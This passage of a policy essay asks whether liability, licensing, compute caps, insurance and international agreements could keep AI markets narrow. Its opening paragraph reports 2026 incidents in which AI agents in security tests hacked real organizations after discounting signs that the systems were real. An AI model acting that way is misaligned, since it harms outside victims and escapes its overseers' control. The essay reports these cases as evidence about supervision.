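In 2026, agents from several leading companies entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and continued their tasks. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report similar events at Meta and Google.

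These tests measured hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would do the same, but they are better evidence about supervision. The companies knew more about these models than any customer could, and they still let them work without anyone to stop them at the boundary of the test. Someone who had to approve each new connection might have noticed that the address belonged to a real business, though a reviewer used to approving everything might not have. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so at least one developer has reduced its models' autonomy after a failure.

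Incidents like these discourage autonomy less than Knight's loss did. Knight's mistake cost the firm its own money within the hour, and every other trading firm could see the loss. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, the victim suffers much of the harm, so the agent's owner has less reason to pay for a reviewer.

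## Can law, liability or buyers keep a market narrow?

Laws could make companies pay for the harm their agents do to other people. Aguirre proposes strict liability for this purpose, along with licensing and limits on computing power. These measures would ban or raise the cost of alternatives to narrow tools, but they wouldn't require anyone to buy a narrow tool.

### What the rules would cost a firm

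The limits are in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Governments would ban any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, the reporting threshold for running a model equals about $5 million worth of Nvidia's newest chips in early 2025. The ban's threshold is 100 times higher, or about $500 million worth.

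Reporting is a small expense for a firm of that size. The cap matters more, because a firm that reaches it can improve its products only through better methods or by specializing. Aguirre suggests that such a firm might use half its allowance for general training and half for training on a narrower range of tasks. No model had reached the cap when he proposed it in March 2025, but developers have added a great deal of hardware since then, and the cap could now apply to models already on sale.

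Strict liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A victim would not have to prove carelessness and could collect full damages from any one of the companies responsible. This would add a cost to every job the system does. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by proving to an agency or approved auditor that its system is weak, narrow, passive, limited in computing power or reliably controllable.

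Licensing adds a cost before the first sale. The requirements below are Aguirre's, and the examples follow from his definitions.

| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No property | Siri | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | AlphaFold | Nothing | Possibly a safety case |
| Two properties | Driverless taxi that drives as well as an expert | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
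| All three | General agent at expert level | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
| Anything above the cap | Any | Banned | Banned |

Even if narrow tools face lighter rules than general agents, complying may cost a specialist more per customer. Suppose a safety case costs $1 million for a narrow tool and $50 million for a general agent. A specialist with 20 customers has to recover $50,000 from each, while an agent's owner with 100,000 customers has to recover $500 from each. Hanson's warning about fixed costs applies here, so a government that wants small specialists to survive may have to pay for their safety cases.

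The exemptions would also leave out some tools that advocates want. A passive system must be almost unable to act "even under modest modification", and connecting a chatbot to a browser is a modest modification, so Karnofsky's all-purpose adviser would probably not qualify. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His accounting rules also count a larger model's computing power toward any narrow model trained on its outputs, so the narrow model could lose the exemption for small models and have to qualify as narrow instead.

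### When liability changes the purchase

Suppose a general agent saves a buyer $30 per job but has a 1% chance each time of causing a $2,000 loss. The expected loss is $20 per job, so a buyer who bears it still gains $10 and adopts the agent. If the law doubles the buyer's liability to $4,000, the expected loss rises to $40, and the buyer rejects the agent because they would lose $10 per job.

If a decent narrow alternative exists, the buyer will switch away from the agent at a much lower level of liability. Suppose a narrow tool saves $10 per job but causes a $2,000 loss once in 1,000 jobs. It is worth $8 per job to the buyer, who still prefers the agent at ordinary liability. If liability for both products rises by more than about 11%, the buyer does better with the tool, although the agent remains profitable until liability has risen by half. Without such a tool, liability has to rise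 enough that the buyer would rather do the job by hand.

Doubling the liability also needs a justification. If $20 is the whole expected harm, a law that drives out the agent makes society $10 poorer per job. The extra liability makes sense if the $20 leaves something out, such as a small chance of a catastrophe.

The rule may fail if it applies to the seller. The next table assumes that the law sets liability at $4,000 and that sellers add their expected liability to the price.

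| Who is liable | Expected liability per job | Buyer's gain per job |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $40 | −$10 |
| A seller that can pay | $40 | −$10 |
| A seller with only $500 | $5 | $25 |
| A foreign seller the courts can't reach | $0 | $30 |

A seller with only $500 pays $500 whether the court awards $2,000 or $4,000, so doubling the liability doesn't change the price it charges. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that the people responsible for an agent may be unable to pay, outside the court's jurisdiction or hard to find. Letting victims collect from any responsible company helps if one of those companies, such as the developer of the underlying model, has the money.

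Even the largest developers may not have enough insurance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One source put the figure much lower, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than either sum.

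Making the buyer liable works even when the seller is foreign, because a domestic court can seize the buyer's assets. It doesn't reach a foreign competitor that uses the agent itself. Suppose a job costs $100 by hand. A domestic firm with the narrow tool, under ordinary liability, does it for $92. A foreign firm with the agent does it for $90 if it pays for the losses it causes and $70 if it doesn't. A call center or software company could lose its customers at those prices. A hospital or taxi company is much less likely to lose them, since few patients or passengers can go abroad for the service.

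Legal scholars disagree about who should pay for harm caused by AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accidents, in which anyone who could reduce the harm but bears none of the cost will take too little care. It finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability for AI agents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors holding the developer alone strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Many countries treat nuclear plants this way. A single liable party is easier to insure, but a limit on damages leaves any harm above it uncompensated. Aguirre concludes that large-scale risks need regulation as well as liability.

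### What insurers have done so far

An insurer could help narrow products by charging less to cover them. So far, though, the main distinction in American policies is whether a system generates content, not how narrow it is. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) quotes a definition that includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses. An insurer could therefore exclude a narrow program that only writes product labels while still covering an autonomous machine that generates no content. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for some kinds of professional and management liability. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), this exclusion applies to the use or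 development of AI in general, so a buyer gains nothing by choosing a narrow system.

Insurers particularly fear that one fault will produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a narrow product, a vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays $20,000 in an average year and almost never more than $40,000. If all the firms use one model that fails for all of them at once, the average is still $20,000, but the insurer pays $2 million in one year out of a hundred. The shared models that made FICO and Falcon cheap to maintain create the same kind of risk.

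It is too early to know whether exclusions change what companies buy. In July, Insurance Journal reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new forms, but one of the forms' writers didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. A lawyer interviewed for the article expected rapid adoption, though she noted that a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

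Other insurers are making agents easier to buy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an insured voice agent that ElevenLabs launched in February 2026, after simulated attacks let insurers measure its risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. These firms will pay for evidence of a failure rate, as advocates of tool AI hoped. But that evidence helps sell any product whose risk an insurer can measure, including a general agent.

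### Purchasing rules and professional standards

Relins and Birks' proposal that British police prefer narrow tools is still only a recommendation, and it faces strong financial pressure because putting a general model to a new use requires only a prompt. A British government review estimated that fully digitizing public services, with AI automation as a central part, could save more than £45 billion a year. A purchasing rule also wouldn't apply when an officer gives a new task to a general model the force already has, and Relins and Birks note that staff are adopting these models on their own. They want a pause now because a force that has trained its staff and promised savings will find it hard to withdraw the model later.

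Large buyers can keep a market tied to one product, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did with FICO's credit score, but FICO's rival was just as narrow. Medical device regulation is the closest example of a rule that has kept broader products out, since the FDA had apparently authorized no generative devices by June 2026. The rule covers what a company sells as a medical device, so it doesn't stop a hospital from using a general model to write letters.

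Professional standards have mostly limited AI's autonomy. EconoFact mentions law firms fined for citing cases that AI had invented. Those fines give lawyers a reason to check what they file, but lawyers who check can use as broad a model as they like. Bank and aviation rules likewise require evidence about a system but don't require customers to choose the narrowest one available.

### Governments and investors in late 2026

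The European Union has the most direct powers over general models. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January, over agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported.

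Even the maximum fine might not change a company's plans. A developer with $40 billion in sales could owe $1.2 billion. If it saw a one-in-four chance of that fine, the expected cost would be $300 million, or 0.75% of sales. It would keep selling agents if they added more than that to its profits, unless it feared losing access to the European market. But developers of narrow models have a cost advantage because they don't have to comply with the rules for general models, though the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses can apply to narrow systems too.

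The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission's authority over unfair or deceptive practices covers both narrow and general products, so the inquiry could make carelessness more expensive without favoring narrow products.

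On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors. A general agent could satisfy all four because none restricts breadth, though the first might restrict its autonomy. Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so British firms may wait years for binding rules.

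Investors, however, push companies to loosen limits on AI. EconoFact points out that lawsuits are reaching AI companies before the industry is profitable, so the companies must pay claims from insurance or from money investors supplied for growth. That gives the companies some reason to be careful, but investors who hoped to profit from replacing labor will resist approval steps that keep the labor in place. A company that limits its agents while its rivals don't may find it harder to raise its next round of funding.

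### Could the United States and China hold back together?

Aguirre proposes that the United States ask its companies to pause the largest training runs and warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't pause too. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate limits and create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that didn't join.

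The best evidence that this could work comes from hardware, because one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre proposes chips that need regular permission to keep running and whose location can be verified. To check a chip's location, an inspector would send it a message and time its signed reply. Light travels about 600 kilometers in two thousandths of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than about 300 kilometers away. This would make it hard to move chips secretly to a country without limits on AI.

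The history of nuclear weapons is also somewhat encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. This partly answers Barnett and colleagues, who used nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that rules couldn't stop. But the nine include the United States, Russia and China, which discouraged other countries from acquiring the weapons while keeping their own. A limit on AI would require these powers to restrain themselves.

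The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret biological weapons program for most of the next two decades. The treaty had no inspections. A data center that uses as much power as a city is much easier to find than a laboratory, so cheating on an AI agreement could be easier to detect.

That advantage would shrink. Aguirre cites estimates that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year and that the computing needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If both trends held for the largest models, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $22 million in three years. The countries would have to keep lowering the cap and renegotiate each time. China's cooperation matters most, but Huawei makes AI chips there, which weakens the threat to cut off China's supply.

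Suppose a country gains 100 from a secret training run if it gets away with it, and loses 150 in trade and chips if others find out. Cheating then benefits the country on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%. A government that believed RAND's estimate of the growth lost without agents would value the run more highly, and one that feared a rival's military use of AI might value it more highly still. Even Britain's milder proposal is diplomatically difficult. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarizing a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight schedule among the obstacles.

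A limit that lasts a few years looks much easier to achieve than a permanent one, because the largest training runs are still expensive and hard to hide. But it would protect investors in narrow tools for less time than UPS needed to recover the cost of its routing system.
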